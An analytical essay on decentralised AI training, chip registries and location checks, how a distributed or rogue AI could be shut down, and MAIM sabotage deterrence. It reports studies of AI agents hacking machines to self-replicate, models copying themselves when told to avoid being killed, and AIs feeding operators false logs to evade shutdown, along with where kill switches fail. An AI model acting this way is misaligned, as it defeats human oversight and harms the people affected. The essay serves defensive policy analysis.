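Each of these runs still relied on some central component. In Covenant-72B, a validator program scored everyone's contributions and chose which ones to use. Pluralis ran a gatekeeper that admitted new machines and assigned them to stages. A government that wanted to stop either run would have had somebody to approach.

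Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Decentralised runs in 2026 don't seem to be growing that fast. Epoch AI estimated that the largest it had found by the end of 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while Covenant-72B, a 2026 run, used about 4.8 × 10^23. A single ambitious project could restore the trend, but for now the gap between decentralised and frontier runs has probably widened.

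The main obstacle to frontier-scale training over the internet is getting enough chips. Epoch AI thinks that existing methods, used together, would make such training technically feasible, but it doubts that anyone will gather the hardware this decade. At the end of 2025, the largest active network had about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre.

The best precedent for training AI on volunteers' computers is Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to medical research. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is about as much as went into GPT-4 and twice the EU's threshold. The comparison is rough because simulating proteins is a different kind of work from training AI, but it suggests that decentralised runs could become a problem for regulators long before they catch up with the leading companies.

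Bitcoin suggests that distributed AI networks could grow larger. The machines that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt AI site. People bought those machines because they expected to be paid, which may be why Covenant's system rewards contributors and Pluralis wants them to own a share of the model.

### Who owns the chips

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think governments can track frontier training wherever it happens. They told Transformer (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*) that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, however many sites they spread the work over. Governments can find out how many chips each company buys. Businesses that rent out chips already know which customers use a lot of them, and could share this information with each other. New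 sites also need new cables, and outsiders can see people digging the trenches for them.

The argument about ownership seems stronger than the one about cables. Google's test across four regions needed little more than the connections data centres often already have. Much larger models would need more, but how much more depends on how quickly the methods improve.

Reinforcement learning further complicates detection. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever worked. Machines can make the attempts separately and need to exchange updates less often. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the company Prime Intellect coordinated the output of more than 800 machines, and those making attempts did four times as much computation as those adjusting the weights. Later tests suggested that the finished model was no better than the one it started from, though Kryś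 and colleagues say that the scattered hardware may not be the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that determined developers could exceed existing thresholds on dispersed hardware, but that chip registries, inspections and whistleblower programmes would largely restore monitoring. This conclusion is based on a simulation that extends well beyond any published run. It conflicts less with Heim and Pilz's view than it might appear to, because they are describing companies that buy chips openly and have little reason to hide, and their case also depends on governments knowing who has the chips.

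The companies are building ever larger sites. When Epoch AI planned its 23-site network, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had a capacity of 350 megawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2, the largest site then operating, at an estimated 946 megawatts. The developer Crusoe has designed a site in Wyoming that could eventually reach 10 gigawatts.

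Epoch AI expected companies to prefer large single campuses, because a single campus has fewer connections that can fail and can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. A company that builds many small sites is betting that no such method will appear. Epoch AI thinks companies will link several sites when they want more than about 10 gigawatts, but that each site will still use hundreds of megawatts or more. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, also expects dispersed chips to add to the giant clusters without replacing them.

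The most advanced development is, if anything, getting easier to find. Rival states can find it too, which affects whether they could threaten to sabotage it. A satellite photograph can show how much computing power a site might have, but a government needs inspectors or the company's records to learn whether the chips are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

### Keeping track of chips

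A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, sell or scrap an advanced chip. Registries are well suited to detecting distributed training because it uses computing power less efficiently than training on a single cluster. A developer who spreads out a training run therefore needs more chips in total, and is more likely to need some that the registry covers.

A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to travel there and back, so a correct answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. A late reply proves much less, since the network may be busy.

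*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026), reports that engineers have demonstrated location checks on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Dorsey complains that at present "we have no idea where they go". NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence that AI chips are being diverted. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a smuggling trade worth billions of dollars, and reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s that American export controls are supposed to keep out of China.

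The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced AI chips and make chipmakers report signs of smuggling. It had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by the spring of 2026, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the bill.

Opponents worry about security as well as effectiveness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law calls location checks unreliable and ineffective at scale, and compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a deliberate back door for the American government. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994, and it never caught on. Supporters reply that measuring a delay is very different from building a back door. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch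 or mechanisms that stop chips from working in the wrong place.

The bill is meant to stop smuggling, so it would only partly help detect scattered training. A location check can show that a chip is in Ohio, where its owner is allowed to have it, but not what the chip is computing or which other chips it is working with. A registry that also recorded owners would provide more of this information, but it would have to account for the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

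A registry would also miss many consumer graphics chips, because millions of people own them for playing games and a government could hardly register them all. The Pluralis run shows that these chips can train a language model together, but also that they are far from being dangerous, since the run used about 1/400 of the computation that would bring a model under the EU's rules. A registry can probably ignore gaming chips for several years, as long as somebody keeps measuring what networks of them can do.

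### Using a model is easier to spread out than making one

Running a trained model takes much less coordination than training it. Copies in training have to keep combining what they have learned, but copies that are only answering questions don't need to communicate. If a model fits on one machine, its owner can run it without an internet connection.

People can also work together to run a model that is too big for any one of their machines. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* describes a network in which each volunteer's computer holds some of a model's layers and passes its results to the next. The network runs Llama 2 70B at up to 6 tokens per second, which is fast enough for a chatbot. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes newer software that makes this easier. It pools the chips in laptops, workstations and servers, and automatically runs a model on one machine or splits it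 across several.

The Petals network generates six tokens per second in each stream, which is slow for a large team of agents. Each of the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project produced about 13 million tokens in 88 hours. At Petals' speed, the same work would take 25 days, even with 10,000 streams running at once. Most people can't afford to run that many agents. For this reason, Kryś and colleagues still regard access to specialised chips as a useful point of control even after a developer has released a model's weights.

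But attackers can do plenty of harm without a large fleet, as those who combined hacking tools with cheap open models showed. Their models came from companies whose data centres are visible to satellites. For years to come, governments may be able to monitor the training of nearly every powerful model and still have little idea who is running the open ones. The best time to intervene with open models is probably before release, while the developer has the only copy.

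## Whether a system running in many places can be stopped

Whether people can stop an AI that runs in many places depends mostly on who controls the machines. A company can switch off a service that runs only in its own data centres. If many people own a model together, or each have a copy, no single person or company can stop it. AI agents that copied themselves onto other people's computers without permission would be the hardest to stop, because the owners might not know the agents were there.

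### A service with one owner

A commercial model may run in dozens of data centres, but its owner can still cancel the agents' passwords or shut the model down everywhere. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that engineers have long built emergency shutdown systems into refineries and chemical plants. A kill switch for AI could disconnect anything from one chip to a whole data centre. Broader switches are more likely to stop the whole system, but they also do more harm to people who rely on the service.

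*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps that people could take to stop an AI in the United States if the owner's switch didn't work, ordered from the most precise to the least.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer or user company | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
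| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Cut the network connections | Internet companies | They miss one |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup generators take over, or the AI is running abroad |

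If each of the six steps had an independent 30% chance of failing, all six would fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. But Colgan and colleagues warn that the failures may not be independent. An AI that gave its operators false records could keep them from noticing the problem, so nobody would attempt the other five steps.

Cutting the power may not stop an AI system. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's power at short notice. If the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court.

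In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into a hacking agent and runs it on rented hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over adapted versions. All the hardware is in one identifiable building, so a shutdown could work, but only if someone discovers the problem and has the authority to act. Cases like this may be hard to spot from outside, since running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

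Politicians disagree about whether to require kill switches. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump has said we "always have something to stop them". Several recent American proposals would require kill switches, and some would let officials order companies to use them. The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). Colgan and colleagues complain that the American proposals concentrate on who should decide to use a switch and neglect how anyone would carry out that decision.

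A shutdown could also disrupt work around the world, so *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations that rely on AI to plan for operating without it. These plans also matter for safety, because officials will hesitate to switch off a dangerous model if they expect hospitals to stop working.

### Models that no single owner can stop

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. A government could make it illegal to keep a copy, but it would have to find every copy to be sure of stopping the model.

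Collectively trained models raise a different problem. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that people who contribute computing power to a training run receive shares in the finished model. Long works at Pluralis Research, the company that wants to train models that nobody can extract from the network. Each participant would hold only part of the model, so participants would have to work together to run it.

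Long regards the "no-off problem" as the most serious long-term risk of collective training. The model keeps running as long as the remaining machines hold all its parts, so stopping it would require many owners to withdraw their machines at about the same time. If the model were valuable, owners would have a financial reason to stay, and newcomers would be drawn to replace anyone who left. If it were good at influencing people, it might also persuade them to contribute more computing power.

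The model is harder to stop when the network has more spare machines. Suppose the network splits a model into seven parts and keeps a copy of each part on ten machines. If 90% of the machines leave at random, the chance that all seven parts survive is only about 5%. With 50 machines for each part, the chance rises to about 96%, although the surviving network would be slow.

A model split across a network so that nobody can extract it is easier to destroy than one that anybody can download. The split model stops working if the network loses every copy of any one part, whereas a single complete copy of an open model is enough to make more.

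Outsiders might also be able to sabotage a training run. Checking every contribution would take a lot of computing, so a network might check only a sample and require a deposit that participants lose if they cheat. A government could then join repeatedly, submit bad corrections and accept the losses. Long suggests this as an emergency measure but notes that it would stop working if the network found an efficient way to check everything. It also wouldn't affect a finished model, which no longer needs corrections. Long thinks the only option left might then be physical, such as disrupting communications.

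Long nevertheless argues that collective training would make AI safer overall, for four reasons:

- Many people would share control of the strongest models, so a few companies would have less power over what everyone else reads and learns.
- Smaller countries could contribute hardware and share ownership, which would reduce their dependence on the countries that lead in AI and might ease rivalry between states.
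- The training data and methods would be public, so users could look for dangerous behaviour that someone had trained into the model on purpose.
- Nobody could take the weights and remove the safeguards privately, because changes would need the agreement of many participants.

The last of these is an advantage over releasing a model's weights. Researchers can know exactly what text a model learned from and still not know how it will behave, so Long overstates the case for public data by claiming that openness would remove the whole risk of hidden harmful behaviour. Shared control helps only if the owners want to act safely. They might vote for whatever earns them the most money, and some could hold much larger shares than others.

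The rule that stops one company from misusing a model also stops one responsible person from switching it off. Owners could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that, for example, a third of them could order a pause. Participants would still have to run software that obeyed the order, and those who stood to lose money might not.

### Copying without permission

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has studied how an AI might spread without any owner's consent. In a 2024 blog post, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes considered a population of AI agents that sustains itself outside human control. Such a population would need a copy of the model's weights, money, computers to run on, and a way to survive attempts to remove it.

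The weights are easy to obtain if the model is open. An agent that runs on a closed model would have to steal them from the developer or find a way to keep running on the developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but it doesn't extend this conclusion to large populations of agents. The report draws on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

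AISI has tested several other steps with simplified versions of real tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying cloud computing time. On a set of 11 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the new computers and keeping their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world, though AI models have improved a great deal since then.

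Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the copying step in May 2026. It gave agents access to computers with planted security flaws. To succeed, an agent had to break into a computer and start a working copy of a model there.

| Model directing the attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6–19% |

Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that the researchers asked the Claude and GPT agents to install Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents did not copy themselves because their weights aren't public. Claude's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it can start a population of Qwen agents. Those agents would then have to spread at Qwen's lower success rate, unless one found a stronger model to copy.

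Palisade also simulated what would happen if the agents did as well outside the laboratory. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours in this simulation, which assumed an unlimited supply of targets. The number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes. At that rate, there would be 169 million after another 12 hours, so they would soon run out of suitable computers even if every computer had a security flaw.

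Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, responded to these results by warning that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to stop because it could spread to thousands of machines. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* repeats his warning but also quotes a critic who compared the test computers to "soft jelly". In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. I think the critics are right that planted flaws make the success rates a poor guide to the real world, but an agent that can try thousands of computers doesn't need a high success rate to spread.

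Most of these tests measure whether agents can copy themselves, and we know less about whether they would choose to. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave 32 models prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", and 11 of them copied themselves, according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). The prompts supplied the motive, but a person could just as easily supply one in the real world and then lose control of what happened next.

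Copies may not need powerful computers for every job. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic used cheap Android TV boxes and gave different models different roles. The experiment didn't produce a fully autonomous worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine), but Anthropic warned that small models might soon be able to spread across household devices. Page's *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026) reports that other researchers have built a cheap prototype worm that uses AI and spreads without human guidance.

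Programs that copy themselves are an old problem, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat from self-replicating AI less novel than it seems. But an ordinary worm usually keeps using the methods its author gave it, so fixing the flaws it exploits will stop it, whereas a worm that uses AI could look for another way to break in.

A rogue population can be stopped at any of several links in the chain. An agent with a 60% chance of getting past each of four links will complete the chain about 13% of the time, and one with a 90% chance at each link will complete it about 66% of the time. As agents improve at every link, the danger can rise faster than their score on any single test. Repeated attempts also improve the agents' odds, though each failure may alert someone.

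### Growth against removal

If some copies escape, their number will grow only if they spread faster than people remove them. Suppose copies multiply at a continuous rate of g per day and defenders remove them at a rate of r per day. Starting from N₀ copies, there will be N₀ × e^((g − r)t) after t days.

If g is 10% and r is 8%, the population grows 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days. Defenders could reverse this by raising r to 12%, which would shrink the population 2% a day and halve it in about the same time.

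The system can recover quickly from a single successful strike. If defenders destroy 99% of the copies and then stop, the remaining 1% has to grow 100-fold to recover, which takes only about 46 days at 10% a day. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 copies under different responses.

| Response | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One strike that removes 99%, then nothing | 2,000 | 810,000 |
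| Remove 8% a day | 18,000 | 60,000 |
| Remove 12% a day | 5,500 | 1,650 |
| One strike that removes 99%, then remove 12% a day | 55 | 17 |

After 30 days, the single strike looks better than removing 12% a day, and officials might be tempted to declare success, but after 90 days it looks far worse. Repeated strikes can also work. If the population grows 10% a day, a strike that removes 99% of it every 30 days would shrink it by about 80% per cycle.

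Real populations wouldn't follow these curves exactly. Growth would slow as the easiest computers filled up. Removal might slow too, because defenders would find the most visible copies first. Even if removal held steady at 12% a day, reducing 10,000 copies to one would take about 15 months, which is a long time for governments and companies to stay interested.

Defenders would have one advantage if the copies were all alike. If security companies learned to recognise one copy, they could probably recognise most of the others, at least until the agents changed their software or switched to another model. The same similarity is dangerous when the copies are supposed to check each other, because they can all fail in the same way.

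Defenders can reduce growth instead of increasing removal. Cloud companies can make it harder for agents to rent computers by checking customers more carefully, and banks can cut off the agents' money by freezing suspicious accounts. In the example with 8% removal, lowering growth from 10% to 6% would reverse the trend, just as raising removal to 12% would. Lowering growth may be easier, since the authorities wouldn't have to find the existing copies.

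### Drastic global options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the think tank RAND, examined three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly by itself. The scenario was an AI that had already spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The country could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shut down the internet, or release other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

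A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that sends damaging voltages through wires and circuits. The pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it is strong over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

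Even then, the AI might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. Power lines are much more exposed, so the attack could cripple the electricity supply that people need and leave many of the AI's computers intact. Other nuclear powers might also think the United States was launching a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

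- Large network companies could stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. The government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's central address directory could switch it off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses without it.
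- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important buildings and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites would still carry some.

These measures would slow the AI's growth but wouldn't remove any copies. They might slow removal even more than growth, because defenders also use the internet to find infected computers and send out repairs. If a shutdown cut daily growth from 10% to 3% and daily removal from 12% to 1%, a population that had been shrinking would start to grow. Meanwhile, people would have to manage without many payment systems, emergency services and industrial controls.

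The third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools would be more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them, and they could get out of control themselves. Restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. But its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal.

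Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. Prevention is therefore especially important, and governments should plan a joint response before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and suggests that these would probably work better wherever people could identify the targets. It shows that there is no reliable global off switch, but not that a rogue AI would be impossible to stop.

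### Why rogue copies might stay weak

The strongest models need scarce hardware. Suppose each copy needs a machine with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which rents for about $50 an hour. A copy would have to earn $1,200 a day to pay its rent, and 1,000 machines would cost $1.2 million a day. To grow by 10% a day, the copies would have to earn 10% more than their costs, even if they spent everything they earned on renting machines. They would also compete for work with legal AI services that don't have to hide from the police.

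Stolen computers are free to use, but most are too weak to run a leading model. A leading model is also difficult to move. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in a little over an hour. If a leading model's files totaled 5 terabytes, sending them over the same connection would take more than four and a half days, and someone might notice the traffic.

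Agents could divide a large model among many weak computers, but it would run slowly. The volunteer network Petals generated only about six tokens per second with a model that is now several years old. A rogue network would also lose machines whenever their owners restarted them or removed the software. Scattered copies therefore seem unlikely to match the teams of agents that companies run in their own data centres.

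Coordination would be another weakness, because copies that exchange messages risk revealing one another. Defenders could also set up false copies to gather information or spread bad instructions. But the copies might not need to coordinate much. Thousands of them could each commit fraud or attack hospitals without communicating, and copies of one model often make similar choices anyway.

Even a large rogue population would not necessarily threaten civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe isn't evidence for the whole path. For a self-copying AI to cause a catastrophe, it would also need a way to do enormous harm, and people would have to fail to stop it or recover from it. For now, a population of weak, self-copying agents seems more likely to become a persistent and expensive form of cybercrime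 than to take over the world. That could change if small models become much more capable, or if the weights of a leading model leak.

### Planning a shutdown in advance

Many obstacles to stopping a distributed system come from people not knowing whom to call. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would have to work out during an emergency, including where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Governments and companies could answer some of these questions beforehand by keeping an up-to-date list of contacts at cloud companies, data centres and network operators, and rehearsing a shutdown with them.

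RAND has run exercises of this kind as a simulated meeting of senior American security officials. *Infinite Potential* describes one in which participants had to advise the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could decide how to deal with other countries. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese operation might threaten China when it needed China's help most.

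Hospitals, banks and power companies could also prepare to disconnect parts of their networks while keeping essential services running. Clean backups would let them erase infected computers without losing their records. These precautions also help against ordinary hackers, so organisations can justify the cost even if they doubt the threat from rogue AI.

Legal powers also need to be prepared in advance, because an AI may be able to move faster than a court. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order. If a model can copy itself to another building in an hour and a court order takes three days, the order will come too late. One solution would be to let officials immediately disconnect a suspicious system from the network for perhaps 48 hours and have a judge decide whether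 to extend the order. This authority would have to be narrow, since a mistaken order could shut down a legitimate business, but two days offline would usually do far less harm than letting a dangerous system spread.

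## Whether states can still deter each other by threatening sabotage

An AI that has spread to thousands of computers may be impossible to remove, so a government that fears a rival's AI has reason to act before the rival finishes it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning that fear into a system of deterrence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect other states to sabotage its project, and this expectation should keep states from trying.

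The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. But a country retaliates after a nuclear launch, whereas under MAIM it would have to disable a rival's AI project before the project was finished.

### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival could control it. An uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, while a controlled one might find ways to locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down incoming missiles, which would leave other states unable to retaliate.

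The quickest route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all the research needed to build better AIs. They imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold overall, ten years of development would fit into one. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

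Fear of a rival's new weapon has led people to consider preventive action before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an AI project as a ladder:

1. Spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
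2. Covert sabotage, such as pressuring an insider to tamper with training data, or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missile strikes or other physical attacks on those sites.
5. Attacks or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

A government would start with the mildest step and escalate only if the rival carried on. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the order of the steps beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

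They claim that MAIM is already the default, because developers can't protect their projects. Burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. On this view, states can begin deterring each other without a treaty, as soon as they notice how vulnerable they all are.

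*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why, in that case, we don't already see countries threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. Perhaps no government yet thinks a rival is close to superintelligence. Sabotage could also be happening in secret, since training runs are unpredictable enough to hide some of it. The second explanation makes the claim hard to refute without providing evidence for it.

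### A plan that needs a target

MAIM is easiest to picture when the target is one enormous project. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence as a desert compound "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". A later defence of MAIM, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), likewise relies on data centres being too big and too hot to hide underground.

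The original paper says very little about distributed development. It suggests that AI inspectors might one day check a data centre without revealing its owner's secrets, and adds that they could help "in the far future when AI development requires less centralization". Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects that such inspectors don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

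Large developers can already train a model across several sites, though satellites can still find those sites. Volunteer networks remain far too small to train a leading model. For now, the distributed project that matters for MAIM is one that a company or government runs across perhaps twenty large data centres.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI uses standard deterrence theory to list seven conditions that a threat has to meet, and concludes that MAIM fails several of them. Some of those failures do not depend on where the hardware is. The table compares a project at a single site with one spread over many.

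| Condition | One large site | Many sites or owners |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach dominance without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because ordinary progress may lead there | Just as doubtful |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | Partly, because they can see the building but not its work | Less, because they have more places to watch |
| Rivals can say clearly where the red line is | Only roughly | Only roughly, and they must also say which sites count together |
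| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Probably | Probably enough to delay the project, but not to end it |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Uncertain | Less likely, because it takes many attacks |
| The threatened loss outweighs the possible gain | Perhaps | Doubtful without wider punishment |
| The threatened party responds to costs | Probably | Probably for one company, doubtful for thousands of owners |

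Distribution does most damage to the conditions about carrying out the threat. The conditions about red lines were weak already.

The last condition is a problem mainly for volunteer networks. A government can order a company to stop, and the company's managers can weigh the risk of an attack. Thousands of owners in different countries can't easily decide together, and each may expect the missiles to hit someone else.

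### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Arnold thinks the greatest weakness of MAIM is that states can't see each other's progress well enough. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a race towards superintelligence and recommend sabotage. American spies could also miss an important new design, allowing China to reach superintelligence first.

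Chips and buildings are the easiest things to count, but they are an imperfect guide to AI progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior officials in Washington said it surprised them. A state watching only data centres would have had little warning. Breakthroughs may also come too quickly for spies to confirm them before leaders have to decide what to do.

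Arnold expects the work to be spread over many laboratories, some with several sites, which gives intelligence agencies far more to cover. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing leading models when he wrote. Monitoring so many sites could produce false alarms. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres and uses one for a dangerous project. A rival's analysts flag a dangerous site 90% of the time, but they also flag 10% of harmless ones. On average they will flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 4.9 harmless ones, so more than four in five of their alarms will be false.

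Better spying would reduce these errors, but the victim may mistake it for an attempt to get ahead. An agent who steals a company's plans to find out how close it is to superintelligence has also stolen what a competitor would need to get there first, so the victim can't tell which purpose the spy had in mind.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't improve visibility. But their reply doesn't show that deterrence will hold, because a threat to sabotage dangerous projects works only if states can tell which projects are dangerous. Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is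 supposed to persuade others to accept inspections.

### One site or twenty

A state can deter an act by making it likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded (deterrence by punishment). The lower four steps of the MAIM ladder are denial, since they damage the project itself, and the top step is punishment.

An attack that destroys a data centre 90% of the time has a 90% chance of ending a project that has one site, no backup and no way to rebuild. If the project instead has 20 equal sites, and the attacks on them succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9^20, or about 12%. On average, two sites will survive, with a tenth of the project's computing power.

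A developer left with a tenth of its computing power may still be able to continue training. If a training run needs 100 days at full power and the attack comes on day 50, the remaining work would take 500 days on the surviving chips. If the developer restores full power after 180 days by repairing chips or renting replacements, it will have done 18 days' worth of work by then and will need another 32 days. The run will finish 212 days after the attack instead of 50, so the attacker gains a little over five months.

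That delay could still be valuable. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States in AI. If the gap is still about that large, a five-month delay would nearly close it. A state that wants to keep a rival from pulling far ahead might settle for such a delay and strike again later if it had to.

MIRI's author has seen something similar in tabletop exercises about superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and slowed each other's progress, but the author had not yet seen espionage, hacking or even physical strikes stop AI development altogether. We can't infer from a few games among volunteers what real governments would achieve, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

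An attacker with enough weapons could still destroy all 20 sites. Two independent attacks on each site would raise the chance of destroying that site to 99% and the chance of destroying all 20 to about 82%. Three attacks on each would raise the chance of destroying all 20 to 98%. But the attacker would then be firing 60 missiles instead of one at another country, and it would be hard to persuade anybody that this was a limited operation.

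Governments may lack the will to sabotage a rival's data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American nuclear policy review in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A country that wanted to sabotage American data centres would have to consider that risk even if it used no missiles. Bombing a data centre would also mean illegally attacking what is now a normal, legal business. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people don't yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect attitudes to change as its military importance becomes clear.

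Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. A cyberattack on AI chips might do no better if the chips were of several makes and belonged to different organisations, because some owners would notice the damage and switch off their machines before the attack reached them. But 20 sites that run the same control software may share a flaw, so one attack could disable them all.

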